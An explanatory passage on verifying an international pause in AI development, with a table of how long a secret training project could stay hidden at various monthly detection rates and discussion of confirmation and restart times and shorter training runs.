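Suppose one state pauses while the other secretly continues at its normal speed, and the pausing state can tolerate falling six months behind. If it needs one month to confirm a violation and two months to restart training, it must detect the violation within three months. The table shows how often a secret project would remain hidden if the chance of detection is the same each month.

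| Chance of detection each month | Still hidden after three months | Still hidden after six months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 73% | 53% |
| 20% | 51% | 26% |
| 50% | 13% | 2% |

If a secret project has a 20% chance of being detected each month, detection takes five months on average, and about half of all such projects would go undetected for too long. No agreement of this kind exists, so nobody knows what the real chance would be. It would probably be high for a run in a declared data centre with inspectors on site, and much lower for research on a few hidden chips.

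A state would have more time to detect a violation if it could confirm the violation and restart its own work faster. It could keep a research team and a data centre ready to resume, although its rival may see this as preparation for breaking the agreement. The time available shrinks if AI speeds up research. If the cheating state progresses at twice the normal speed, it makes six months' progress in three. The other state would need all three months to confirm the violation and restart, leaving no time to detect it.

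To stop a state from creating a dangerous model, inspectors have to find the training run before it ends. A training run that takes 90 days on 32,000 chips takes only 30 days on three times as many. Inspections every three months could miss the shorter run, and by the time anyone discovered it, the state could have copied the model to places the inspectors don't know about.
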